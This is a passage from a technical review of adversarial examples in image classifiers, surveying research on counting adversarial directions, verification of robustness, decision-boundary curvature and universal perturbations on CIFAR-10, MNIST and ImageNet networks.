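There are only nine wrong classes, so some of the 50 directions around each image must lead to the same class. Paiton and colleagues measured the mix of classes by its entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if all nine are equally common. In the standard ResNet-50, car images had the lowest entropy (1.01), followed by frog images (1.12), and truck images had the highest (1.79), so errors from car images were concentrated in fewer classes than errors from truck images.

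In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes and lowered it for bird and ship. The largest rise was for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training spreads the nearby errors over more classes and makes them less likely to fall in classes similar in meaning to the original.

The evidence for a general effect is weaker in the larger network, where entropy rose for only six classes and the average rise was 0.07, compared with 0.18 in ResNet-50. Adversarial training raised entropy for the cat class from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50 but lowered it from 1.53 to 1.41 in the larger network. Each class had only ten images, so results for individual classes may be partly due to chance.

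### Why MNIST gave fewer directions in 2026

Paiton and colleagues also ran the constrained search on 500 MNIST images, 50 for each digit, and found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 per cent of them. When they trained the networks from five different random starts, the number of directions varied only slightly.

The perturbations were also much longer than on CIFAR-10. At a length of 2, the standard network's accuracy was 1.77 per cent along the first direction but 93.55 per cent along the tenth. At a length of 6, or about 55 steps per pixel, its accuracy along the tenth was still 16.55 per cent.

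Paiton and colleagues think the search struggled because nearly every MNIST image lies close to the limits of valid pixel values. Two perturbations are orthogonal only if the products of their changes to each pixel add up to zero. If two valid perturbations both change a pixel whose value is 0, both must raise it, and if they both change a pixel whose value is 1, both must lower it. The product is positive in either case. Only pixels with values in between can give negative products, and these make up less than a fifth of an average MNIST image.

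Orthogonal perturbations of an MNIST digit therefore have to change mostly separate sets of pixels, and each new one has fewer pixels left to use. The same limits affected sampling between the directions, where 90 per cent of the boundary crossings in six-dimensional subspaces of the standard network were outside the valid range. CIFAR-10 photographs have many more intermediate values, so changes of one or two steps rarely reach the limits.

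The low MNIST count partly reflects how the digits are stored, so it isn't good evidence that MNIST networks have simpler boundaries. It also doesn't directly refute the 2017 average of 44, because the networks and search methods were different. The 2017 method clipped its perturbations, but it spread the gradient evenly over many directions, while the 2026 search took the shortest direction first.

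### Larger images and transformers

The only count for ImageNet-sized images appears to be the one in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues extended the gradient-aligned construction to the ℓ∞ norm. Their solution gives each perturbation a pattern of pluses and minuses. For four directions, the patterns are

- (+, +, +, −)
- (+, +, −, +)
- (+, −, +, +)
- (−, +, +, +)

Any two of these patterns agree in two places and disagree in two, so they are orthogonal. The method makes a perturbation by repeating one pattern across the whole image. Each plus moves a pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, and each minus moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Three quarters of the changes raise the loss and one quarter lower it, so each perturbation has about half the effect of a fast gradient sign perturbation. With 100 directions,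 55 per cent of the changes raise the loss and 45 per cent lower it, so each perturbation has a tenth of the effect of a fast gradient sign perturbation.

When k directions are orthogonal plus-and-minus patterns, each keeps about 1/√k of the full effect, compared with 1/k when each changes a separate group of pixels. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues prove that no set of such patterns can do better. They assign pixels to places in the pattern at random, because otherwise the pixels with the largest gradients might all fall where one pattern has a minus.

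They tested 500 correctly classified images on each of three versions of Inception v3, with budgets of 4, 10 and 16 steps and a limit of 100 directions per image. In the standard model, they found more than 50 orthogonal adversarial directions for 30 per cent of the images, but they don't say which budget this figure refers to. If they clipped pixel values, this probably changed the angles less than on MNIST, because photographs have fewer pixels at the extremes.

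The second version was trained on perturbations from a one-step attack. At budgets of 10 and 16 steps, the method found no adversarial direction for about 80 per cent of its images, and at least 90 for most of the rest. The images with none may still have been vulnerable, because this training had made the loss curve sharply near each image, so the gradient there no longer pointed towards errors. With a budget of 16, a one-step attack raised the model's error rate only from 22.0 to 26.6 per cent. When the attack made a small random move before following the gradient, within the same total budget, the error rate was 64.8 per cent.

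The third version had also trained on perturbations made for other networks. Only a small fraction of its images had many directions, but it was about as vulnerable as the second version to the attack with a random start. A method that relies on the gradient at the original image can therefore badly undercount adversarial directions. The constrained search recalculates the gradient as it moves, so it should undercount less, but nobody seems to have run it on ImageNet-sized images.

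No one appears to have published a count of orthogonal adversarial directions for vision transformers either. The ImageNet experiments by Godfrey and colleagues used a convolutional network and measured attack success rates in random subspaces, not the number of directions around each image.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how quickly the number of neighbouring data points grows with distance from an image. If doubling the radius around the image multiplies the number of neighbours by eight, the data there are locally three-dimensional, because doubling the radius of a three-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by eight. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) used this measure to detect adversarial examples. It is easy to mistake for a count of adversarial directions, but it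 describes only how the data are distributed around the image.

Ma and colleagues estimate this from the distances r₁ to rₖ between an image and its k nearest neighbours, in order of distance:

estimate = −k / (ln(r₁/rₖ) + ln(r₂/rₖ) + … + ln(rₖ/rₖ)).

For four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. For distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5. The estimate is high when the neighbours are all nearly the same distance away.

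The estimates used distances between the network's activations at each layer, with neighbours taken from batches of 100 unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples had clearly higher estimates in the later layers than normal or randomly perturbed images. A detector trained on the estimates from every layer scored a Carlini and Wagner adversarial example higher than a normal or randomly perturbed image 98.9 per cent of the time. For a one-step gradient attack, the figure was 82.4 per cent.

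Ma and colleagues argue that, in theory, the value for an adversarial example is the dimension of the adversarial subspace in which it lies. In practice, they calculate it from the distances to neighbouring unmodified images, without testing whether another perturbation would cause an error. Moving an image away from the data can make its nearest neighbours more nearly equidistant and so raise the estimate, however many adversarial directions the image has.

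The estimates also depend on how the attacker made the adversarial example. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied κ, the lead that the wrong class must have over the others in Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89 per cent of adversarial examples that had only just crossed the boundary but 43 per cent of those with a required lead of 20, even though they retrained it for each setting. A detector trained on a mixture of five settings caught fewer than 45 per cent at every setting.

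The detector also flagged only 1 to 18 per cent of Carlini and Wagner examples made for a different CIFAR-10 network. This is weaker evidence against the detector than its dependence on κ, because the target network still classified at least 84 per cent of those images correctly. The number of orthogonal directions around an image within a fixed budget doesn't depend on κ, which sets how far past the boundary the attacker goes, so a measure that changes with κ can't replace a direct count.

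## Counting regions and images instead of directions

Researchers also use "the number of adversarial examples" for three quantities that have little to do with directions: the number of separate adversarial regions around an image, the number of image files within the perturbation budget that a classifier misclassifies, and the share of random perturbations that cause an error.

### One perturbation for many images

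Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, looked for a single perturbation that changes the labels of many images at once, each to its own chosen class. For example, the same perturbation might have to make the classifier label a cat as a tree, a tortoise as a plane and a house as a dinosaur. Fort found it by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all n images and their chosen classes.

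The main experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels and a ResNet50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In batches of up to about 160 images, 200 steps were enough to make the network classify every image as its chosen class. In larger batches, more images reached their chosen class in total, but some did not, probably because the search concentrated on the easier ones. Starting from random noise instead of photographs made no visible difference.

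Fort uses a toy model to turn this result into a number of regions. Suppose that N regions surround each image, and that the network confidently predicts some class in each of them. A perturbation that lands in such a region gives one image its chosen class with probability 1/C, where C is the number of classes. If the outcomes for different images are independent, it succeeds for all n images with probability 1/Cⁿ. Among N perturbations, about N/Cⁿ should work. For at least one to work, N must be about

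N ≈ Cⁿ.

With C = 1,000 and n = 160, this gives 10^480. Fort states the estimate more loosely as 10^O(100), meaning the exponent is roughly in the hundreds.

### What the estimate counts

The toy model uses N for both the number of regions around one image and the number of perturbations available to the search, which can be very different. Suppose there are two classes and two images, A and B, with two pixels each. Only the first pixel affects the label near A, and only the second affects it near B. Each image then has two regions, one on either side of its boundary. The same perturbation, applied to both images, can still produce any of the four pairs of labels, because it can change the two pixels separately. The formula would give each image four regions instead of two.

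With 160 such images and 160 pixels, one perturbation could produce any of 2^160 (about 10^48) combinations of labels, even though each image would have only two regions. In general, the multi-attack result requires each image to have one region per class within range of the perturbation, which is 1,000 regions for an ImageNet network. This objection is elementary counting, not a cited result. The figure of 10^480 is better read as the number of label combinations that one perturbation can produce across 160 images. It is evidence that the regions are arranged very differently around different images, not that each image has 10^480 of them.

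Fort tested how different the images have to be by attacking 64 noisy copies of one photograph. With little noise, no single perturbation could make the network assign the copies to 64 randomly chosen classes. The copies became as easy to attack as 64 separate photographs only when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3, and at that level the network no longer recognised the original object. Independence is therefore a reasonable assumption for unrelated photographs but not for images close together.

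*Multi-attacks* also reports experiments on the area around a single image. In one, adding the same perturbation to a picture of an airplane one, two, three, four or five times produced a different chosen class each time. In another, Fort found two perturbations that define a plane through pixel space, and chose the labels of 288 points on it. The points labelled "laptop" spell "AGI", and those labelled "turtle" outline a tortoise. These results show directly that the label can change many times around one image, but they don't give a count of regions, because patches that look separate in a plane may connect outside it.

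The multi-attack search also didn't limit the size of the perturbations. Fort notes that their ℓ∞ norms were large compared with 8/255 even at 224 by 224 pixels, where they were smallest. The number of regions, whatever it is, therefore doesn't describe perturbations small enough for people to miss.

Comparisons between networks are more informative than the estimate, because they don't depend on the toy model. Fort trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and attacked 128 images at once. The more networks Fort averaged into an ensemble, the fewer images a single perturbation could convert. A ResNet50 trained on randomly assigned CIFAR-10 labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels, and a single perturbation converted more images. Memorising random labels forces a network to separate images that look alike, so its regions may be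 more finely divided, but the experiment doesn't measure that directly.

### Image files within the budget

Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so only a finite number of images lie within an ℓ∞ budget of a given image. At a budget of 8/255, each value can stay the same or move by up to eight steps either way, which gives 17 options. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are 17^3,072 possible images, or about 10^3,780. The number is smaller if some values are too close to 0 or 255 to move the full eight steps both ways. In an entirely black image, each value has only nine options, and the total is about 10^2,931. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the total without those limits is about 10^185,000.

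Even if only one in 10^1,000 of the files near a CIFAR-10 image caused an error, the image would still have 10^2,780 adversarial neighbours.

In the linear argument, suppose there are two classes and that moving every value four steps in its most harmful direction is enough to cause an error. Moving each value independently by any whole number of steps from four to eight in that direction must then also cause an error. This gives at least 5^3,072 adversarial files, or about 10^2,147, although they are only about one in 10^1,633 of the files within the budget. They all lie in one region on the same side of a flat boundary, where greedy search would find one direction.

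The number of files therefore depends mostly on the image format. It is still large enough to rule out some defences. As Fort points out, nobody could add all these images to a training set with their correct labels.

### Changing one pixel

The number of possible images is more manageable if only one pixel may change. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each with 256³ possible colours, so about 17 billion images differ from it in at most one pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched these images with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and recombines them. Each of the 400 candidates specified a position and a colour, and the search ran for at most 100 rounds. It used the network's confidence scores but not its gradients.

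Each attack here changes the values of only one pixel, as far as the pixel limits allow. Changes to different pixels are orthogonal, so counting the vulnerable pixels also counts orthogonal adversarial directions. Turning a black pixel white is a change with an ℓ2 length of √3, or about 1.73, which is almost the same as the length of changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

The attack succeeded on 22.6 to 35.2 per cent of original CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. It succeeded on 63.5 to 72.9 per cent of images in a version of the dataset from the competition site Kaggle, which includes some blurred, rotated or damaged images. The attack on the original images was also more restricted, so image quality may not explain the whole difference. On ImageNet, AlexNet misclassified 16 per cent of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 23 per cent in the wrong class.

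Su and colleagues also report that the average Kaggle image could be perturbed into 1.7 to 2.3 wrong classes. This figure counts classes rather than pixels, so an image with one vulnerable pixel could have the same score as an image with a hundred.

### Exact and approximate counts

Quantitative verification measures how many inputs make a network violate a stated requirement, such as keeping an image's label. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) did this for binarized networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1 and whose units are on or off. They shrank MNIST digits to 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels and translated the network and the requirement into a logical formula. A program then estimated how many inputs satisfy the formula. Each estimate has at least an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the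 true number.

For a network with one block of 100 units, the averages over 30 test images were:

| Pixels flipped | Possible images | Adversarial images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 5,051 | 561 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 26,631 | 16.5% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 685,415 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 16,765,457 | 22.3% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of adversarial images grows about 30,000-fold while their share only doubles. Most of the growth comes from the increase in the number of images that the budget allows.

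Baluta and colleagues also compared their networks before and after adversarial training. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the original network had fewer adversarial images with up to two flipped pixels. However, 15 of the 16 differences are smaller than a factor of 1.8, so the guarantee on the estimates is too loose to show which network was better.

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) made such counts faster and added proofs that a separate program can check. Their counter imposes random constraints that each roughly halve the set of solutions. If k solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is k·2ᵐ. The counter produced fully checked answers for 827 of 960 benchmark problems, compared with 41 for the earlier method. Yang and colleagues describe previous solver-based methods as limited to "toy-sized" networks with hundreds of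 units.

Counting unsafe inputs is harder for ordinary networks. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that the task is #P-complete, which means no efficient solution is known. Their exact method keeps halving the input space until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe parts. It took more than three hours for networks with two inputs, and didn't finish within 24 hours for networks with five. A randomised version handled ten inputs in five hours, still far fewer inputs than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. It estimated, with at least 99 per cent confidence, that between 74.25 and 77.23 per cent of one network's input space was unsafe.

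Other methods calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of an error and tighten them step by step. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) cut solving times on several benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applied a related method to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. It splits the problem according to whether a given ReLU unit is on or off, because the unit is exactly linear in each case. The method determines whether the probability meets a chosen threshold, which is enough for many purposes and much easier than an exact count.

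### Estimating the share by sampling

For large networks, researchers estimate the share of inputs near an image that are adversarial by testing a random sample of them. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call this share the adversarial density. They tested ImageNet networks with up to about 50 million hidden units, using roughly 650,000 samples per image to decide whether the density was below about one in a thousand. A CIFAR-10 image that passed the same test, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8/255, could still have around 10^3,777 adversarial neighbours.

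They also searched for the largest budget at which the density stays below the threshold, and compared it with the shortest perturbation an attack could find. Across 38 networks, the average correlation was 0.86 for projected gradient attacks and 0.84 for Carlini and Wagner's. The two measures can still rank classifiers differently, for example if one classifier has a thin sliver of errors close to the image and few others, while another has no errors nearby but many farther out.

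Plain sampling can't measure very small shares. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates them in stages. The method starts with random perturbations and keeps those that bring a wrong class's score closest to the original class's score. It then randomly alters the kept perturbations to make new ones, accepting only those that bring the scores at least as close, and repeats the process until the wrong class scores higher. If each stage keeps a tenth of the perturbations and errors appear after 20 stages, the estimated share is 10^−20. Plain sampling would need about 10^20 attempts on average to find one error. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the probability that a random perturbation doesn't cause an error as a training objective.

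### From noise errors to the nearest error

If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate under random noise determines the distance to the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part has standard deviation σ whatever the number of dimensions. For a boundary at distance r, the error rate μ is therefore the probability that a normal variable exceeds r/σ, which gives

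r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1 per cent puts the boundary at 2.33σ. With σ = 0.1, that is 0.23.

The noise itself is far longer, because its length is about σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image this is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions it would be only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. The table applies the formula to a flat boundary in the pixel space of CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.1:

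| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in a trillion | 0.70 | 8 |

Making errors ten billion times rarer, from 1 per cent to one in a trillion, only triples the distance.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two versions of Inception v3. For each image, they found the noise level that gave an error rate of 1 per cent and used projected gradient attacks to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were farther away than predicted. In two-dimensional slices through pixel space, an error found with noise and an error found by an attack lay in the same connected region, which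 is evidence against the idea that errors lie in isolated pockets.

For one photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at only 0.024. How often noise produces one wrong class is therefore little help in estimating the distance to another.

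Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if 1 per cent of the noisy copies are errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance to an error. But the theorem does not limit how far the original image is from an error. A classifier that was wrong only on points more than about 5.7 from the original would also have an error rate of about 1 per cent in this noise, yet the original would be about 5.7 from its nearest error instead of 0.23. The evidence that real networks are closer to the flat case comes only from the experiments.

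Training on noisy images moved the nearest errors farther away, though less than adversarial training did. Several published defences that only hid the gradient from attackers did not improve performance on noisy images, so Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences on such images. Resistance to small adversarial perturbations usually accompanies resistance to noise, but an adversarially trained MNIST network improved on a standard network only in the former. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

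## The shape of the boundary and what images and models share

A flat decision boundary explains the distances in random subspaces and most of the error rates in noise. It doesn't explain how a CIFAR-10 image can have 50 orthogonal adversarial directions, because with nine flat boundaries a greedy search would find at most nine. The boundary must therefore bend near the image. It might curve smoothly along a few directions, be jagged, or enclose many separate pockets of error.

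### Curvature and its sign

The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, so smaller circles curve more, and a straight line has a curvature of 0. A surface can curve by different amounts in different directions. A drinking straw, for example, curves around its width but not along its length, whereas the curvature in every direction is 0 for a plane and 1/R for a ball of radius R. The principal curvatures at a point are the curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions in the surface, which include the directions of greatest and least curvature. A surface in three dimensions has two principal curvatures at each point, and a decision boundary in the pixel space of CIFAR-10 has 3,071.

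Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where the boundary bends away.

Suppose an image lies at distance r from the nearest boundary point, and a flat slice through both points cuts the boundary in an arc of a circle of radius R. If the curvature is positive, the image is inside the circle, at a distance of R − r from its centre. When the image moves at right angles to the shortest perturbation, Pythagoras's theorem puts the crossing at a distance of

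√(2Rr − r²).

| Radius of the arc | Sideways distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 2r | 1.7r |
| 5r | 3r |
| 50r | 9.9r |
| 500r | 31.6r |
| Flat, or negative curvature | never reached |

Positive curvature therefore allows a greedy search to continue after it has used the shortest perturbation for every wrong class. In the standard CIFAR-10 model, the distance to the boundary along the tenth direction was typically at most about two and a half times the distance along the first. If both crossings lie on the same circular arc, its radius is at most about 3.6 times the distance to the first crossing, so the boundary curves sharply relative to its distance from the image.

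### How much the boundary curves

Let F be the score difference between two classes and H the table of its second derivatives. Apart from the sign, the curvature of the boundary along a direction v of length 1 within it is

vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

The numerator is the rate at which the slope of F changes along v, and the denominator is the steepness of F. In a ReLU network, F is piecewise linear, so the boundary consists of flat facets joined at creases and the formula gives zero almost everywhere. Paiton and colleagues avoided this by training their networks with a smooth activation function. Some earlier researchers estimated the second derivatives from small finite steps instead.

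Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, using the first ten adversarial directions of each. Every boundary point they measured had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary is saddle-shaped there. In the standard model, the average curvature over all directions tended to be negative. This is compatible with a greedy count of 50 adversarial directions, because the average over 3,071 directions can be negative even if the curvature is strongly positive along several dozen of them.

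The decision boundary curved notably more within the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Random subspaces mostly miss the sharp bends, which helps explain why formulas that assume a flat boundary work so well for them.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more in adversarial subspaces than in random ones and more near the images than farther away. A smaller test on the WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions per image, gave similar curvature profiles.

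The sharp bends are also few, according to *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), which first circulated as *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017). The researchers examined the boundaries of two small convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most principal curvatures were close to zero. The rest included both positive and negative values but skewed negative.

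The boundary curves along many of the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and extracted a common set from them. When they tested this set on 1,000 other images, LeNet's boundary still curved far more along the leading common directions than along random ones. The leading directions look like small patches of stripes.

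The first 200 common directions span a subspace with 6.5 per cent of the dimensions of pixel space. Noise within that subspace changed many more of LeNet's labels than noise at right angles to it. Fawzi and colleagues also projected several kinds of vector onto the subspace and measured how much of each one's length remained:

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation (*DeepFool*) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
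| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Image gradient (roughly, a slight shift of the picture) | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Squaring these figures gives the share of squared length that lies in the curved subspace, which is about 41 per cent for LeNet's typical adversarial perturbation and 1 per cent for the difference between two photographs. The directions to which the network is most sensitive are therefore not the ones in which photographs differ most.

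A *DeepFool* perturbation moves the image just to the other side of the boundary, so the sign of the average curvature reverses. Fawzi and colleagues used this to tell perturbed ImageNet images from originals, with more than 95 per cent accuracy for GoogLeNet. Detection got worse as they lengthened the perturbations, because the image was then farther from the boundary they were measuring. The average curvature for original images is negative in the preprint's text but positive in one of its tables. The text agrees with the later result from Paiton and colleagues, so the table's labels are probably swapped.

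### Do the earlier curvature formulas work?

Paiton and colleagues tested their curvature formula and two older ones on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. Their formula was exact apart from rounding error. The older formulas, which project the second derivatives onto the surface, both had large average errors.

One of these formulas is more accurate than its errors suggest. On a sphere of radius 0.1 in ten-dimensional space, every curvature should be 10, and this formula was wrong by 1 on average. The average error would be 1 if nine of its ten values were right and the last were 0. Such a sphere has only nine principal curvatures, and the tenth value belongs to the direction perpendicular to the surface. For a CIFAR-10 network, one extra zero among thousands of values would hardly matter.

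The other formula has a worse problem because it doesn't scale the gradient to length 1 before projecting, so the value for the outward direction can become enormous. At a radius of 10, the average error was about 150,000. In a real network, such a value could also distort the directions that the formula identifies as most curved. The preprint by Fawzi and colleagues gives this formula but describes it as a projection onto the boundary. That description is correct only if the gradient has length 1, so the mistake may be only in the notation. Paiton and colleagues accept that earlier researchers may have calculated the right values for their own cases. Their own measurements also support the main earlier findings that curvature is concentrated in adversarial directions and that vulnerable networks have more of it.

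### Pockets, spikes and connected regions

Szegedy and colleagues guessed in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. If so, an image perturbed so that the classifier labels it "puma" would lie in a pocket that is not connected to the region containing images of real pumas.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by looking for a path between two points with the same label. Their algorithm first tries the straight line. If the line leaves the class, the algorithm moves its midpoint to the nearest point with the right label and repeats the process on each half. The researchers tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

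- two unmodified photographs with the same predicted label;
- a photograph and an adversarial example made from a picture of something else;
- a photograph and a random point perturbed until the network gave it the same label.

They found a path every time. They checked each path only at sampled points, so they could have missed a very thin gap. The algorithm also doesn't keep pixel values within the valid range. But 1,000 successes with adversarial examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that these examples lie in isolated pockets.

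The regions are connected but not convex. A random mixture of two photographs from the same class kept its label about 80 per cent of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually lost it. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89 per cent of the straight lines between correctly classified images of ships stayed within the class, and that routes made of several such lines joined every pair. The paper calls the region star-shaped, but these figures don't establish that any single point has an unbroken straight line to every other point in the region, as the term requires.

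Connected regions alone don't rule out something close to the pocket hypothesis, because in thousands of dimensions, long thin corridors could link tiny pockets and the algorithm would still find its paths. Stronger evidence comes from the width of the regions. When Paiton and colleagues sampled random directions between an image's adversarial directions, many of them also reached the boundary, and the average distance to it grew smoothly as they added dimensions. Narrow corridors or sharp spikes would have produced abrupt changes and many more misses. Together, connectedness and width make the isolated-pocket hypothesis untenable for the networks tested.

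A boundary without pockets could still be wrinkled. Burfitt and colleagues measured the boundary's volume, which corresponds to length for a curve and area for an ordinary surface. Within the same region, a wrinkled boundary has more volume than a smooth one, as a ragged coastline is longer than a straight one. They sampled points at random and used the fast gradient sign method to test whether the label changed within a small distance of each point. The share of points where it did is roughly proportional to the boundary's volume, because those points fill a layer of fixed thickness around the boundary.

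They compared networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Among convolutional networks, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate, but for fully connected networks the relationship varied with the dataset. This is evidence that well-suited networks learn simpler boundaries, but it doesn't show how smooth any one boundary is, because a boundary's volume also grows when a network adds more smooth surface. The one-step attack can also miss a nearby boundary, and it did so more often away from the data in networks trained for a long time.

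### One perturbation for most images

If many images share sensitive directions, a single perturbation might change the labels of most of them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a perturbation that stays within a size limit and changes the network's label for a chosen share of all images. Unlike Fort's multi-attacks, this perturbation doesn't have to give each image a class chosen in advance, but it does have to work on images that the search never used.

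The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time:

1. It adds v to the image and checks the label.
2. If the label has changed, it goes on to the next image.
3. If not, it uses *DeepFool* to find the shortest extra perturbation that changes the label, and adds that to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, it moves v back to the nearest point within the budget.

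The algorithm passes through the set repeatedly until v fools the network on enough of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and tested v on 50,000 others. On the 255-step scale, they limited v to either an ℓ2 length of 2,000, about 4 per cent of the length of an average image, or an ℓ∞ length of 10.

| Network | Labels changed, ℓ2 budget | Labels changed, ℓ∞ budget |
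|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These rates count any change of label, including on images the network had already misclassified. The researchers call the perturbations "quasi-imperceptible" based on example pictures. The 10-step limit is slightly above the 8 steps at which most people in the bird trial noticed a perturbation, so attentive viewers might well notice these too.

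A perturbation made from 500 images, one for every two classes, changed more than 30 per cent of GoogLeNet's labels on new images. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) describes a different method that reached 56 per cent with as few as 16 images.

Universal perturbations are also numerous. Running the algorithm on the same images in five different orders gave five perturbations, each at least 84 degrees from the others. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training VGG-F on images with universal perturbations added, a new universal perturbation still changed 76.2 per cent of the network's labels, down from 93.7 per cent. Repeating the procedure brought no further improvement.

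### Why the same direction works for so many images

A random perturbation of length 2,000 changed 10 per cent of CaffeNet's labels, while a universal one changed about 85 per cent. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, no single perturbation could do much better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore collected the shortest perturbation for each of many images, which is perpendicular to the nearby boundary. They found that most of these perturbations lay close to a subspace with relatively few dimensions. A random perturbation from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind changed 38 per cent of the labels on images not used to define it.

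If the boundary is flat near each image, that could partly explain why one universal perturbation works on many images. The explanation assumes that the perpendiculars from the images to the boundary all lie in a subspace of m dimensions. An image at distance r from the boundary then typically reaches it after moving about r√m along a random direction in that subspace, if it can move either way. For a linear classifier, m is at most one less than the number of classes. But in trained networks the perpendiculars spread over more dimensions than there are classes, so this explanation predicts longer universal perturbations than the ones that work.

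Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, added the boundary's curvature to the explanation. If the boundary bends round most images along the same direction v, each of those images can cross it by moving along v, even if v is at right angles to the perpendicular from each image to the boundary. Moving either way along v works, so a single perturbation can fool nearly all the images. With a linear two-class model and equal numbers of images in each class, a fixed perturbation can push only half of them towards the boundary and pushes the rest away. The researchers proved that small universal perturbations exist if there is a subspace in which the boundary is positively curved along most directions for nearly all images.

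To test this on LeNet, they averaged the second derivatives at the boundary points nearest to 100 CIFAR-10 training images and took the directions of greatest positive curvature. Random perturbations from the resulting subspace changed nearly 85 per cent of labels on new images, at a fifth of the length required with ordinary random noise. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar rate. Random perturbations from a subspace of perpendiculars to the boundary changed fewer labels. The original algorithm doesn't measure curvature, yet slices of the boundary along the perturbations it found for CaffeNet and LeNet also showed strong positive curvature.

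This is good evidence that shared curvature matters in small networks. Patracone and colleagues (2024) and Liu and Canu (2024) build perturbations by combining universal directions, and Paiton and colleagues cite both papers as further support for large adversarial subspaces. However, the directions in a universal subspace work for many images, while the 50 directions around a single image come from a greedy search for the nearest crossings for that image, whether or not they would work for another.

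### The directions that networks use to recognise classes

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that networks rely on the shared directions to classify ordinary images. This suggests that a designer could not remove these directions without affecting what the network does well.

For each class, such as "frog", they moved images of other classes to the boundary with that class and averaged the second derivatives there. This gave them the most positively curved, most negatively curved and flattest directions. They then moved test images along each one:

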